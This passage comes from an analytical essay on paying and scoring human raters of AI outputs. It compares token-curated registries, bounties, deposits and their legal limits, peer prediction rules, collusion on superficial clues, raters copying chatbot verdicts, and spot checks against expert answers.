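In Tsoukalas and Falk's model, voters earn money only through the price of their tokens. In Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's model, voters also earn a reward for voting with the majority, which can conflict with their interest in the token price even when everyone knows exactly how good an entry is.

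Take a challenger and two voters who each hold 100 tokens, worth $1 apiece. The deposit is 20 tokens, half of a forfeited deposit goes to the winner of the dispute, and losing voters forfeit 10 percent of their tokens. The challenger's own tokens count against the entry, so a single vote to reject is enough to keep it out. If P is the price of a token after the entry joins the list, each voter ends up with the following:

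| | The other voter accepts | The other voter rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Vote to accept** | 105 × P | $90 |
| **Vote to reject** | $120 | $105 |

When both voters accept, they split 10 tokens from the challenger's deposit. A voter who rejects alone collects 10 tokens from the applicant's deposit plus the 10 that the other voter forfeits.

Joint rejection is always an equilibrium, because a voter who departs from it ends up with $90 instead of $105. Joint acceptance is an equilibrium only if 105 × P is at least $120, so the entry must raise the token's price by at least 14.3 percent.

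Suppose an entry would raise the token price by 10 percent. Each voter would have $115.50 if both accepted it and $105 if both rejected it. But each does better by rejecting it, whatever the other does, so both reject it. Slashing causes most of this problem. Without it, joint acceptance would need a price rise of only 4.8 percent.

The challenger has a similar temptation. If the entry is let in, the challenger holds 100 tokens at the new price, while a successful challenge leaves 110 tokens at the old price. Challenging is therefore more profitable whenever the entry would raise the price by less than 10 percent. The challenger can count on both voters to reject in that range, so a registry with these settings would keep out every applicant that offered so small an improvement.

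In this example the price has some influence because each voter can change the result. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari show that with more than two voters, unanimous acceptance and unanimous rejection are both equilibria after any challenge, regardless of the entry's quality. For example, if ten voters hold 100 tokens each and nine vote to accept an entry that would halve the token's price, the tenth ends up with 101 half-price tokens by voting to accept and 90 by voting to reject.

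When an entry would raise the price, all voters are better off if everyone accepts it. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari suggest that voters might therefore settle on this outcome, but they stress that nothing guarantees it. They also point out that the list might depend on the order in which candidates apply, since voters could become more selective as the registry improves and reject a candidate they would have accepted earlier.

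### Paying voters with new tokens

Many token holders don't vote. To increase participation, *Enhancing Engagement in Token-Curated Registries via an Inflationary Mechanism* (Wang and Krishnamachari, 2018) proposes creating new tokens after each vote and giving them only to those who voted. Each voter's holding grows by a fixed percentage, so non-voters' share of the registry's tokens shrinks. At 2 percent per vote, a small holder who sat out 50 votes in which everyone else took part would lose about 63 percent of their share.

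The payment doesn't depend on how people vote, so it rewards them for voting but relies on the other incentives to encourage good votes. Wang and Krishnamachari simulated 100 voters deciding on 50 items, with informed voters right 85 percent of the time and uninformed ones right 15 percent. When most voters were informed, informed, active voters did best. But at 5 percent inflation, uninformed people who voted often ended up richer than informed people who seldom voted.

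Their algebra shows that inflation can weaken the penalty for bad votes. A voter who is always wrong and forfeits 5 percent of their tokens in each vote still gains tokens if inflation is above about 5.3 percent. Those tokens lose their value in the long run because the total supply grows faster than the voter's holdings, but someone who only wants to stay for a few months may not care.

For a company with paid raters, the equivalent is a flat fee per item, which it probably pays already. The company seldom has a problem with low turnout, because it assigns the items itself.

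### Why nobody watches a clean list

Registries leave the search for bad entries to challengers. Let π be the share of entries that are bad, C the cost of looking at one, and R the bounty for finding a bad one. Looking at an entry picked at random pays only if

π × R > C.

In the earlier example, a successful challenger won 50 tokens. If checking a college costs 4 tokens and voters always decide correctly, searching for bad colleges is profitable only while they make up more than 8 percent of the list. Each successful challenge lowers that share, so challengers would stop searching once it fell to about 8 percent.

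Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) models it as a game in which one player posts the result of a computation and another can pay to check it. If every posted result were true, the checker would stop checking, and the first player would then start posting false results. In the only equilibrium, both players randomize, and the share of results that are false is C / (R + L), where C is the cost of checking, R is the reward for catching a false result, and L is what the checker loses when one slips through. If the checker has nothing at stake, L is zero and the share is C / R, the point at which checking breaks even.

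Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove a broader version in *It Takes Two*. If checkers can only report "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking has a cost, then no payment rule has an equilibrium in which workers and checkers are all reliably honest. When nobody cheats, a checker who reports "success" without looking gives the same answers and saves the cost. *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, on a forum for Ethereum researchers, makes the same point.

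In Mamageishvili and Felten's game, a larger bounty can reduce checking because it comes from the cheater's deposit and so discourages cheating. If an undetected false result is worth 100 to the cheater, the checker checks half the time when the bounty is 100 and a third of the time when it is 200, but fewer false results get through with the larger bounty.

The bounty needed to make searching for errors worthwhile is simpler to calculate for AI ratings because chatbots don't decide whether to make a mistake based on the chance of getting caught. If 5 percent of answers contain an error and checking an answer costs $2, the bounty must be above $40. If the model improves and the error rate falls to 0.5 percent, the bounty must be above $400. If two raters then check the same answers and split the bounty, it must be above $800.

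This is the same calculation as the k/(1 − q) condition for majority rewards, but the bounty costs much less per item. At a 5 percent error rate, a careful rater earns a $40 majority reward on nearly every item, but a $40 bounty only on the 5 percent of items with an error. The bounty therefore averages $2 per item, which equals the cost of looking.

The saving depends on two conditions. First, the company must be able to tell real errors from false alarms and charge raters for the false alarms, since a rater could otherwise collect all the bounties by flagging every answer without reading it. In this example, a charge of a little over $2 per false alarm would make that strategy unprofitable. The challenger's deposit in a registry serves the same purpose. Second, the company would need a trusted expert to examine the flagged answers, though not the rest.

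The second condition is that errors stay common enough to be worth looking for. A rater who reports nothing may have found the answer sound or may not have read it. Mamageishvili and Felten note that the system's designer could post false results on purpose, often enough to keep the checkers looking. A company with raters would do this by planting known errors in the answers.

### Shares and bonuses for raters

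The closest substitute for a registry token is a share in the company. Abadi and Brunnermeier (2025), in *Token-Based Platform Governance*, conclude that a token that carries only voting rights and a claim on the platform's income is equivalent to an ordinary share. Shares would therefore have the same free-rider problem, on a much larger scale. A rater with $10,000 of stock in a company worth $100 billion owns one ten-millionth of it. A check that costs the rater $5 would have to add $50 million to the company's value to pay off through the share price.

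A deferred bonus for a small team works better, because each member's share is larger. Suppose four raters equally split a bonus that depends on the accuracy of their joint work. If a check costs a rater $5 and is worth $20 to the company, the rater will do it only if the company adds the whole $20 to the team's bonus, since a quarter of the $20 just covers the $5. Individual bonuses don't have to be split, but the company then has to find out how accurate each rater was. Any plan to pay raters later for labels that turn out well also requires the company to find out how accurate they were, so delaying payment doesn't help in work where nobody can establish the right answer.

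### Deposits from people with little money

Deposits appeal to companies because they make incentives cheaper. Suppose a company wants raters to end up $8 better off when they agree with the majority than when they don't, and a careful rater agrees with the majority 91 percent of the time. If raters earn a $2 fee when they agree and lose a $6 deposit when they don't, this rater earns $1.28 per item on average. A plain $8 bonus for agreeing creates the same incentive but costs the company an average of $7.28 per item.

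Raters pay for that saving, and many of them may not have the money. In Wang and Krishnamachari's simulation, voters who ran out of tokens to stake couldn't vote. A deposit would also exclude raters without savings, however good their judgment. Raters who could pay the deposit wouldn't have access to that money while they worked. Mamageishvili and Felten count the interest lost on deposits as a cost of their system, and that cost would be higher for a rater who had to borrow.

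Risk makes deposits even more expensive. Suppose a rater must deposit $90 and has a 9 percent chance of losing it despite careful work, for an average loss of $8.10. Economists often assume that losing half of one's savings hurts equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, a rater with $10,000 in savings would want about $8.13 in extra pay to accept the risk, and one with $100 would want nearly $15. Deposits motivate poorer raters most, but those raters also need the most extra pay to accept the risk.

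In some places the law is a bigger obstacle than the cost. California's *Labor Code section 402* forbids employers to take a cash bond from employees or applicants unless the worker looks after property of the same value or regularly receives goods to deliver or sell, and rating AI answers involves neither. A deposit in tokens would still fall under the rules on bonds, because *Labor Code section 406* (1937) counts any property that a worker puts up under an employment contract as a bond. Under *Labor Code section 405*, the employer must hold such property in trust and may only use it to settle accounts with the worker or return it. Giving it to the raters who voted with the majority would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

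The Philippines, which has a large outsourcing industry, has similar rules. Its Labor Code, as quoted by Alburo Law Offices, forbids deposits against loss of or damage to an employer's equipment, except in trades where they are customary or the labour secretary considers them necessary. According to *G.R. No. 111474 August 22 1994 Case Brief Digest* (2024), deposits against shortfalls in the money workers hand over to their employer are also illegal. A deposit against bad labels looks more like a deposit against shortfalls than one against lost or damaged equipment.

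These laws protect employees, but companies often treat online raters as independent contractors. A new treaty may narrow that gap. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted its first binding standards for platform work on 12 June 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) entitles platform workers to the full payment due to them, less lawful deductions, whether or not they count as employees. In *Making Gig Work Pay*, Ruwan Subasinghe, the legal director of an international federation of transport unions, goes further and reads the treaty together with an older one on wages as barring platforms from making deductions on their own authority, including payments that workers make to get or keep work. This is an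 advocate's interpretation and does not bind courts.

The treaty takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so mid-2027 at the earliest, and only in countries that ratify it. The United States voted against it, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*.

Slashing would be particularly awkward under a clause that lets workers ask for a review when an automated decision deprives them of money they are due, and requires the platform to ensure appropriate human involvement. If software slashed a rater's earnings for disagreeing with the majority, the reviewer might have to work out who was right, which is the task the majority reward was meant to avoid. A bonus that the contract promises only to raters in the majority is safer, because a rater in the minority was never owed it.

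Some labelling projects take deposits from raters. A company that doesn't want to do this can use the prospect of future work as an incentive instead. Someone who earns $2 an hour more from rating than from the next-best job, and expects another 200 hours of it, has $400 to lose by being dropped. That is a large stake for a person with no savings, and the rater doesn't have to hand over any money in advance. But the risk of being dropped only encourages careful work if the company can tell who has been careless.

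## Models of scoring raters against each other

The majority reward pays for any match between raters, however they reached it. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that also compare raters only with one another, but pay for answers that carry information about what other raters will say.

Suppose an AI has handled the easy items, and two raters independently label each of the remaining doubtful ones "accept" or "reject". Three quarters of these items deserve rejection. A rater who checks each item is right 90 percent of the time, whether the item deserves acceptance or rejection, so that rater labels 70 percent of them "reject".

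If the company pays a bonus for every match, two honest raters collect it on 82 percent of items, because they are both right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. A rater who stops checking and always says "reject" still matches an honest partner on 70 percent of items. Honest work is an equilibrium when the bonus is large enough, but the raters earn more if both always say "reject", because they then match on every item.

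### Treating an answer as a forecast

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed the original rule for scoring raters against each other. It treats each answer as a forecast of what another rater will say.

1. The company works out how likely a second rater is to say "reject" after each possible answer from the first. In the example, the chance is 87 percent after a "reject" and 30 percent after an "accept".
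2. The first rater answers, and the company looks up the forecast that goes with the answer.
3. When the second rater has answered, the company scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best on average by giving their real probabilities.

One such formula doubles the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, then subtracts the sum of the squares of all the forecast's probabilities. Here a "reject" earns 0.97 if the second rater also rejects and −0.52 otherwise. An "accept" earns 0.82 if the second rater also accepts and 0.02 otherwise. "Reject" is the riskier answer, so a rater who found nothing wrong has no reason to give it just because it is common.

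In an example from Miller and colleagues, buyers rate a product, and 65 percent of them have a good experience. A buyer who had a bad experience still thinks the next buyer has a 54 percent chance of a good one, so a bonus for matching the next buyer's rating would give this buyer a reason to lie. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, this buyer loses an average of 0.69 points by reporting honestly and 0.75 by lying.

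Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium in which any rater who deviates alone loses money. They also show that multiplying all the scores by a large enough number makes the raters' effort worthwhile. In the accept-or-reject example, checking raises a rater's average score from 0.52 to 0.72 when the other rater is honest. If a check costs the rater $2, each point must be worth more than $10 to make checking worthwhile. Raters can leave this calculation to the company if they trust it to do it properly.

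The company needs to know in advance what share of items deserves rejection, and how often raters wrongly accept or wrongly reject an item. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these figures from past ratings, which works only if the past raters were careful.

The rule also leaves the idle equilibria in place. If both raters always say "reject", each earns 0.97 on every item, and if both always say "accept", each earns 0.82, while honest work earns 0.72. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) changes the rule to punish raters when everybody gives the same answer. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), the honest equilibrium then pays more than any other, but the company still needs full knowledge of raters' prior beliefs.

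Such repairs are limited when two raters judge a single yes-or-no item. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that any rule that asks only for answers and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an equilibrium in which nobody checks anything and everybody earns more than in the honest one. A better rule for two raters therefore has to ask them for more than answers or use several items.

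### Rewarding answers that beat the predictions

In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004), each rater gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the raters collectively predicted.

In the example, raters who find an item sound predict that 70 percent of the others will accept it, and raters who find a fault predict that 13 percent will. If the item is sound, 90 percent of a large group accept it, while the average prediction is only 64 percent. If it is faulty, 90 percent reject it, while the average prediction is 81 percent. In both cases, the right answer is more common than predicted. If all the raters say "reject" without looking and predict that the others will too, no answer is more common than predicted, so they gain nothing from agreeing.

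Prelec proves that truthful answers maximise a person's expected score even if that person expects to be in the minority. The company needs no advance knowledge of the items or the raters. However, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that the guarantee requires the number of raters per item to grow without limit, which is too expensive when each rater is paid. Rating projects with three people per item therefore can't use the serum in its original form. A later version works for small groups, but raters earn the maximum under it by all giving the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues also consider predictions cumbersome to collect and describe people as "notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities".

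### Subtracting the agreement that takes no work

Dasgupta and Ghosh use several items instead. Their rule for yes-or-no judgements, often called a multi-task rule, pays for agreement on a shared item and deducts agreement across different items:

1. Take an item that both raters judged. Each earns a point if their answers match.
2. Take a second item that only the first rater judged and a third that only the other rater judged. Each loses a point if those two answers match.

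Raters who agree because they looked at the same item will match more often in the first step than in the second, while raters who always say the same thing will match equally often in both. Two honest raters match on 82 percent of shared items and on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of pairs of different items, so their average score is 0.82 − 0.58 = 0.24. If one rater always says "reject" and the other is honest, they match 70 percent of the time in both steps and score zero. If both always say "reject", they match every time in both steps and also score zero.

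| | Bonus for each match | Miller and colleagues | Dasgupta and Ghosh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters check | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| One always says "reject", the other checks (idle rater's score) | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Both always say "reject" | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more. This holds even if raters differ in ability and treat some items differently from others. The result requires that some items deserve rejection and others don't, that raters who try are more accurate than chance, and that raters don't know whom the company will compare them with or which items will count for the deduction. The company doesn't need to know how accurate its raters are or how many items deserve rejection.

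An equilibrium in which raters idle still exists, because a rater whose partner ignores the items earns zero whatever they do. But idling no longer earns more than working, and Dasgupta and Ghosh show how to remove this equilibrium. If each item has any positive chance of going to a trusted rater who reports honestly and is right more often than chance, full honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium. A company could therefore mix a few reliable experts into its pool without telling the other raters who they are.

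The rule is also cheap on average. If a check costs $2, each point has to be worth $2 / 0.24 = $8.33, and a careful rater then earns an average of $2 per item. Checking raises the chance of a match only from 70 to 82 percent, so a plain bonus for matching would have to be $2 / 0.12 = $16.67, and a careful rater would earn an average of $13.67 per item.

Part of this saving comes from negative scores, which a company may not be able to charge to its raters. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a point to every payment, but that raises the average to $10.33. Settling accounts once per batch would be cheaper. Over a batch of 50 items, a careful rater would average 12 points in total and almost never finish below zero. If the company wrote off negative totals, an idle rater would average about 2 points per batch.

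This works less well when errors are rare. If a share h of items deserves rejection and careful raters are right with probability p, their average score is

2 × (2p − 1)² × h × (1 − h).

With 5 percent of items faulty, the score falls from 0.24 to 0.06, and a point has to be worth $33 to cover a $2 check. With 0.5 percent faulty, it has to be worth $314. Luck also matters much more when faults are rarer. Even at 5 percent, roughly a fifth of careful raters would finish a batch of 50 with a negative total. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a related result for people who correct an AI's work. If their pay depends only on accuracy, including accuracy measured by agreement with other people, that pay has to grow without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

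### Scales with more than two grades

Many rating forms have more than two options, which lets raters cheat the multi-task rule by merging neighbouring grades. Suppose two raters compare answers on a four-point scale of "A much better", "A slightly better", "B slightly better" and "B much better", and each uses every grade a quarter of the time. They choose the same grade on 46 percent of shared items and 25 percent of the time across different items, for a score of 0.21. If both report "much better" whenever they would have reported "slightly better", they match whenever they favour the same answer, which happens on 78 percent of shared items and 50 percent of the time across different items. This raises their score to 0.28, so the company pays them more even though their ratings contain less information.

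Shnayder and colleagues prove that the simple rule is safe when a rater who sees one grade should think the other rater less likely than usual to give any different grade. This condition suits a question such as whether an animal swims, flies or walks, but seldom a quality scale, where a rater who would give a 2 should expect many 3s from others. In 325,523 students' peer assessments from 17 online courses, they found that most questions with three or more grades failed the condition.

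Their remedy, the correlated agreement rule, counts two grades as agreeing if they appear together on the same item more often than chance would predict. Suppose this is true of identical and neighbouring grades on the four-point scale. Honest raters then agree on 92 percent of shared items and 62.5 percent of different ones, for a score of 0.295. Raters who merge the two grades on each side into "much better" score 0.28, so merging no longer raises their score.

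The company has to know which pairs of grades are positively correlated between raters, but not how strongly. If it does, Shnayder and colleagues prove that no joint strategy earns more than honest work and that every strategy in which someone answers without looking at the item earns strictly less. Two raters and three items are enough for this result. A company that doesn't know which grades are correlated can learn it from the ratings, if it has many items and accepts an approximate guarantee. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), a rater who is dishonest while the others are honest is sure to earn less, as long as no two grades are positively correlated with exactly the same grades. If two grades are, raters can swap them without earning less.

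### Choosing the better of two answers

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents the rules of Miller and colleagues and of Prelec as precedents for collecting honest feedback to train AI. But the multi-task rules don't fit comparisons between answers well, because they assume that items are independent. Comparisons among the same three answers are connected, since if A beats B and B beats C, A probably beats C.

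*Carrot and Stick* (2024) turns that connection into a payment rule for comparisons. Suppose one rater says that A is better than B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If A really is better, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The first rater therefore gains a point if the second says C beats B and loses one if the third says C beats A. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, and it pays at least as well as any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same rule to turn their impressions into answers.

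*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring raters on plain agreement is enough under suitable conditions. A rater ranks several answers, gains a point for each pair that another rater put in the same order, and loses a point for each pair in the opposite order. Four answers make six pairs, so two raters who disagree about one pair each earn 5 − 1 = 4 points.

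Plain agreement failed in the accept-or-reject example because one verdict was more common than the other. When two answers are shuffled, neither is more likely to be the better one before anyone reads them. A rater who reads them and prefers A has some reason to think others will too, so the honest choice is always more likely to match theirs. Chen and colleagues prove this for a broad class of models in which raters perceive the same underlying quality with different amounts of error.

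The company has to shuffle the answers separately for each rater. Always choosing the left-hand answer paid well in the earlier panel of three because everybody saw the answers in the same order. With separate shuffling, two raters who always choose left pick the same answer only half the time, while two careful raters still do so 82 percent of the time. Separate shuffling also prevents the drift towards one answer that Frongillo and colleagues described, because the left-hand answer is no longer the same for everyone. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing the answers as well, so that raters can't coordinate on a particular wording.

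Under most peer prediction rules, honest reporting maximises a rater's average score. But a rater who needs a minimum score to get more work might prefer a safe dishonest strategy to an honest one with a higher average. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, honest reporting gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) had developed rules with this property for ordinary labels, but Chen and colleagues report that this stronger guarantee could make payments much less sensitive to a rater's accuracy. In their simulations of ranking, plain agreement tracked accuracy better than the six other scoring methods they tried.

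### When raters have different tastes

The comparison rules assume that raters are trying to perceive the same thing. Suppose instead that 80 percent of raters like detailed answers and 20 percent like short ones, and that every comparison offers one of each. A rater who likes short answers would match a random colleague 20 percent of the time by saying so and 80 percent of the time by pretending to like detailed ones.

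Chen and colleagues tested their rule on real differences of taste, using people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The actual rankings usually earned more than random ones, and average pay fell as the researchers scrambled a ranking further. For some scores, however, the actual rankings no longer gave the better chance of reaching them. The people who ranked the sushi were not working for these payments, so the test doesn't show how people with unusual tastes would respond to them.

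Prelec's rule works better for questions of taste. Suppose people who like short answers guess that 35 percent of others share their preference, while everyone else guesses 20 percent. Someone who likes short answers then expects 35 percent to choose them, while the average prediction is about 25 percent. Someone who likes detailed answers expects 80 percent to choose those, while the average prediction is 77 percent. Each expects their own answer to be more common than predicted, which the rule rewards. A company could use the rule for a survey that puts the same few comparisons to hundreds of people, but not for most of its labelling.

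The calculation assumes that people start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they infer from their own taste. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to AI models, shows that a related rule can still provide an approximate guarantee when starting beliefs differ, but only with many participants.

Some ratings may not express any taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make up an opinion on the spot from the wording or context of the question. In two datasets, they found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions. For 18.6 percent of prompts, dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. If a question pushes many raters toward the same answer, their answers will predict one another, and a peer prediction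 rule will reward them for it.

### Agreement from clues that take no work

All of these rules count unexpected agreement as evidence of careful work. But raters can also produce it by using the same clue, if that clue varies from item to item and is easier to read than the item itself.

Suppose two raters agree to say "reject" whenever the prompt has an even number of words, which is true of half the prompts. They match on every shared item and on half of the different ones, so the multi-task rule gives them 0.5 points per item, about twice what honest raters earn. Dasgupta and Ghosh exclude this by assuming that raters can't collude because they don't know their partners. But raters could agree on such a rule through a message in an online forum, without knowing whom the company will compare them with.

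Raters can also match without communicating if they rely on the same clue. Two raters who always choose the longer answer will match every time, even if the answers are shuffled separately for each of them. A company can reduce this problem by choosing pairs of similar length, but the answers may still differ in formatting or tone. Chen and colleagues identify such clues as the main case in which their rule fails, and give the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions. Time pressure makes these clues more tempting. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that tight deadlines lead to superficial judgements and can inflate agreement.

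A chatbot's opinion is the most dangerous clue because it may be more accurate than the rater's own. Suppose a chatbot is right about 95 percent of the items in the accept-or-reject example, and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters' mistakes.

| | Chance of a match | Multi-task score |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters check | 82% | 0.24 |
| One copies the chatbot, the other checks | 86% | 0.27 |
| Both copy the same chatbot verdict | 100% | 0.40 |

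Here a rater does better by copying than by checking, even when the other rater is honest. Honest work is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and raising the value of a point cannot change that. Shnayder and colleagues discuss the general objection that raters may coordinate on an unintended clue, and the proposal to check some reports against ground truth instead.

### Correcting for a chatbot's answers

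*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the correlated agreement rule to discount agreement that raters could have produced by copying a chatbot. The company asks a chatbot to judge the items and groups them by its verdict. It then applies the rule within each group, so the shared item and the item used for the deduction always have the same chatbot verdict.

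Raters who copy the exact verdicts the company has all say "reject" in one group and "accept" in the other, so they match as often across different items as on shared ones and score zero. Careful raters still score above zero because they agree on some of the chatbot's mistakes. But in the example their score falls from 0.24 to about 0.06, so a point has to be worth about $35 to cover the $2 cost of a check. People can add little to an accurate chatbot's verdicts, so paying them only for what they add requires large payments for rare events.

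In practice a rater may use a different chatbot, or get a different answer from the same one. Zhang and colleagues examined how much this matters in two collections of human ratings. One contains 3,459 social media comments that five workers had each marked as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contains 10,461 comparisons of two chatbot answers, each rated by two ordinary raters and two experts on a five-point scale. The researchers had five language models, including GPT-4, label the same items three times each.

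Before the correction, an expert's preferences had more in common with GPT-4's than with another expert's, so an expert could have gained by copying GPT-4 under an ordinary peer prediction rule. After the researchers corrected for a second set of GPT-4 answers, the experts had more in common with each other than with GPT-4. The correction worked less well when the cheater's model differed from the company's. For a company that doesn't know which chatbot its raters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest computing a score with each of several candidates and keeping the lowest.

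Even with the same model, the correction didn't remove all the agreement between copied answers, so it can't guarantee protection against every form of cheating. A weaker guarantee covers raters who either do the work honestly or skip it by copying a chatbot or answering at random. It doesn't cover raters who blend their own judgment of an item with a chatbot's.

The researchers next replaced some of the real raters with simulated cheaters: up to 20 percent who copied a chatbot, up to 20 percent who answered at random and up to 20 percent who nearly always gave the most common answer. Each figure below is the chance that a randomly chosen real rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater who copied GPT-4, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

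| Ratings | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Corrected for chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Correcting for the chatbot made little difference for the three kinds of offensive content but a large difference for preferences, the ratings most like those used to train AI. In nearly all cases, the company could get better results by having a chatbot label only half the items than by using the uncorrected rule.

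A score of 0.85 is useful for deciding whose work to inspect but too low for docking pay automatically, since a cheater would outscore a real rater in 15 percent of such pairings. Some errors may come from the test, because the researchers had to treat all the original raters as honest. The test measured only detection, so it can't show how raters would change their behaviour if their pay depended on the score.

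The correction depends on people sharing some insight that the chatbot lacks. Zhang and colleagues warn that if AI becomes much better than people at a task, the remaining agreement between people may consist of shared mistakes, which the rule would then reward. Their five AI models are now old. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a more recent comparison on text-labelling tasks, found that AI models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, while crowdsourced workers agreed with the coders less. The study didn't apply Zhang and colleagues' correction, so some distinctly human agreement may remain. But a company that wants to pay for that agreement should first measure how much there is, using the strongest chatbot its raters could be copying.

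## Models of scoring raters on questions with known answers

A company can compare some of its raters' answers with answers it trusts, rather than only comparing raters with one another. It can have an expert redo a random sample of items, which is called a spot check. Or it can mix in items with known answers, called golden questions, without telling raters which ones they are. A rater's pay then doesn't depend on what other raters do, so raters gain nothing by trying to match one another.

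In the accept-or-reject example, a careful rater is right 90 percent of the time, and each check costs the rater $2. An expert who is always right redoes a tenth of the items, and the company pays a bonus each time the rater matches the expert. Always saying "reject" would match 75 percent of the time, so the bonus must be at least $2 / (0.1 × (0.90 − 0.75)) ≈ $133 for checking to be worthwhile. At that bonus, a careful rater earns an average of $12 per item. If the company also deducts for matches between answers to different items, as Dasgupta and Ghosh do, always saying "reject" earns nothing on average, and the careful rater's average can fall to $2 per item.

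### Spot checks or peer prediction?

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that a company with a few experts usually shouldn't combine spot checks with peer prediction. Their running example is a class of students who grade one another's essays, with teaching assistants as the trusted graders. Every student can see at a glance how long an essay is and how neat its formatting is.

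They first prove that no peer prediction rule can guarantee that honest work pays best, unless its designer knows in advance how raters' judgments are related. Suppose a clue that students can see without reading the essays varies across essays and students in the same statistical pattern as careful judgments. Payments depend only on the grades, so students who use the clue earn as much as those who read carefully. Students don't need to agree on a clue. In a later summary of the work, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) note that students who each combine several superficial features could arrive at similar grades on their own.

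Gao and colleagues then compare two ways of using trusted graders. Both check a share of the items and pay raters for agreeing with the trusted grade. On the remaining items, one pays a flat fee and the other uses peer prediction. They prove that the peer prediction method never needs fewer checks than the flat-fee method, although it uses more information. This holds for all the peer prediction rules they examined, including those of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues.

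The accept-or-reject example shows how large the difference can be. Honest raters score 0.24 against each other and 0.30 against an expert who is always right. Raters who say "reject" whenever the prompt has an even number of words score 0.50 against each other and zero against the expert. If the company pays a flat fee on the other items, it needs enough checks to cover the $2 cost of honest work. If it uses peer prediction on them instead, it also needs enough checks to make honest work pay better than the word-counting trick.

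| Value of a point | Share to check, with a flat fee otherwise | Share to check, with peer prediction otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 33% | 64% |
| $100 | 7% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 0.7% | 47% |

In the last column, raising the value of a point hardly helps because it also makes the trick more profitable. Under a flat fee, the trick earns nothing extra. Any positive chance of a trusted rater was enough for Dasgupta and Ghosh only because they had ruled out shared clues, so idle raters earned zero.

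The comparison is a little unfair to peer prediction because it is based on how many checks would make honest work the most attractive equilibrium, which matters if raters are likely to settle on the same trick. If they aren't, peer prediction can make honest work an equilibrium without any experts. Gao and colleagues also leave out the cost of the rewards, which is reasonable when the rewards are grades but less so when they are wages. Still, a flat fee with occasional checks is simpler to explain than peer prediction, and a rater can work out the best response without guessing what anyone else will do.

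A company with very few experts might use a hierarchy, which Gao and colleagues credit to other researchers. Trusted graders check the raters in the top layer, and peer prediction is used to score the layers below. Honest work at the top then supports honest work further down, but only if each rater knows which layer they are in.

Spot checks don't stop raters from using a clue that is more accurate than their own judgment. If a clue took no effort to use and were always right, no number of spot checks would get raters to look further, and, as Gao and colleagues observe, the company wouldn't want them to. The chatbot in the earlier example was right 95 percent of the time. Copying it scores 0.34 against the expert, while checking scores 0.30, so spot checks also reward copying. Unlike peer prediction, though, they never reward raters for sharing the chatbot's mistakes.

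### When careful people disagree

Spot checks are a weaker test of a rater's care when the expert and the rater may legitimately prefer different answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges a share of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Suppose 90 percent of people would prefer one of two answers, and the expert is as likely as anyone else to be in the minority. A careful rater then agrees with the expert 82 percent of the time. If only 70 percent would prefer that answer, agreement drops to 58 percent. A rater who always flips a coin agrees 50 percent of the time in both cases.

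On three of the four preference datasets in the paper, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checked comparisons to distinguish fully careful raters from partly careless ones with reasonable confidence. For a rater who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them every week. Liu and colleagues point out that a company able to pay for this could hire the experts to do the labelling.

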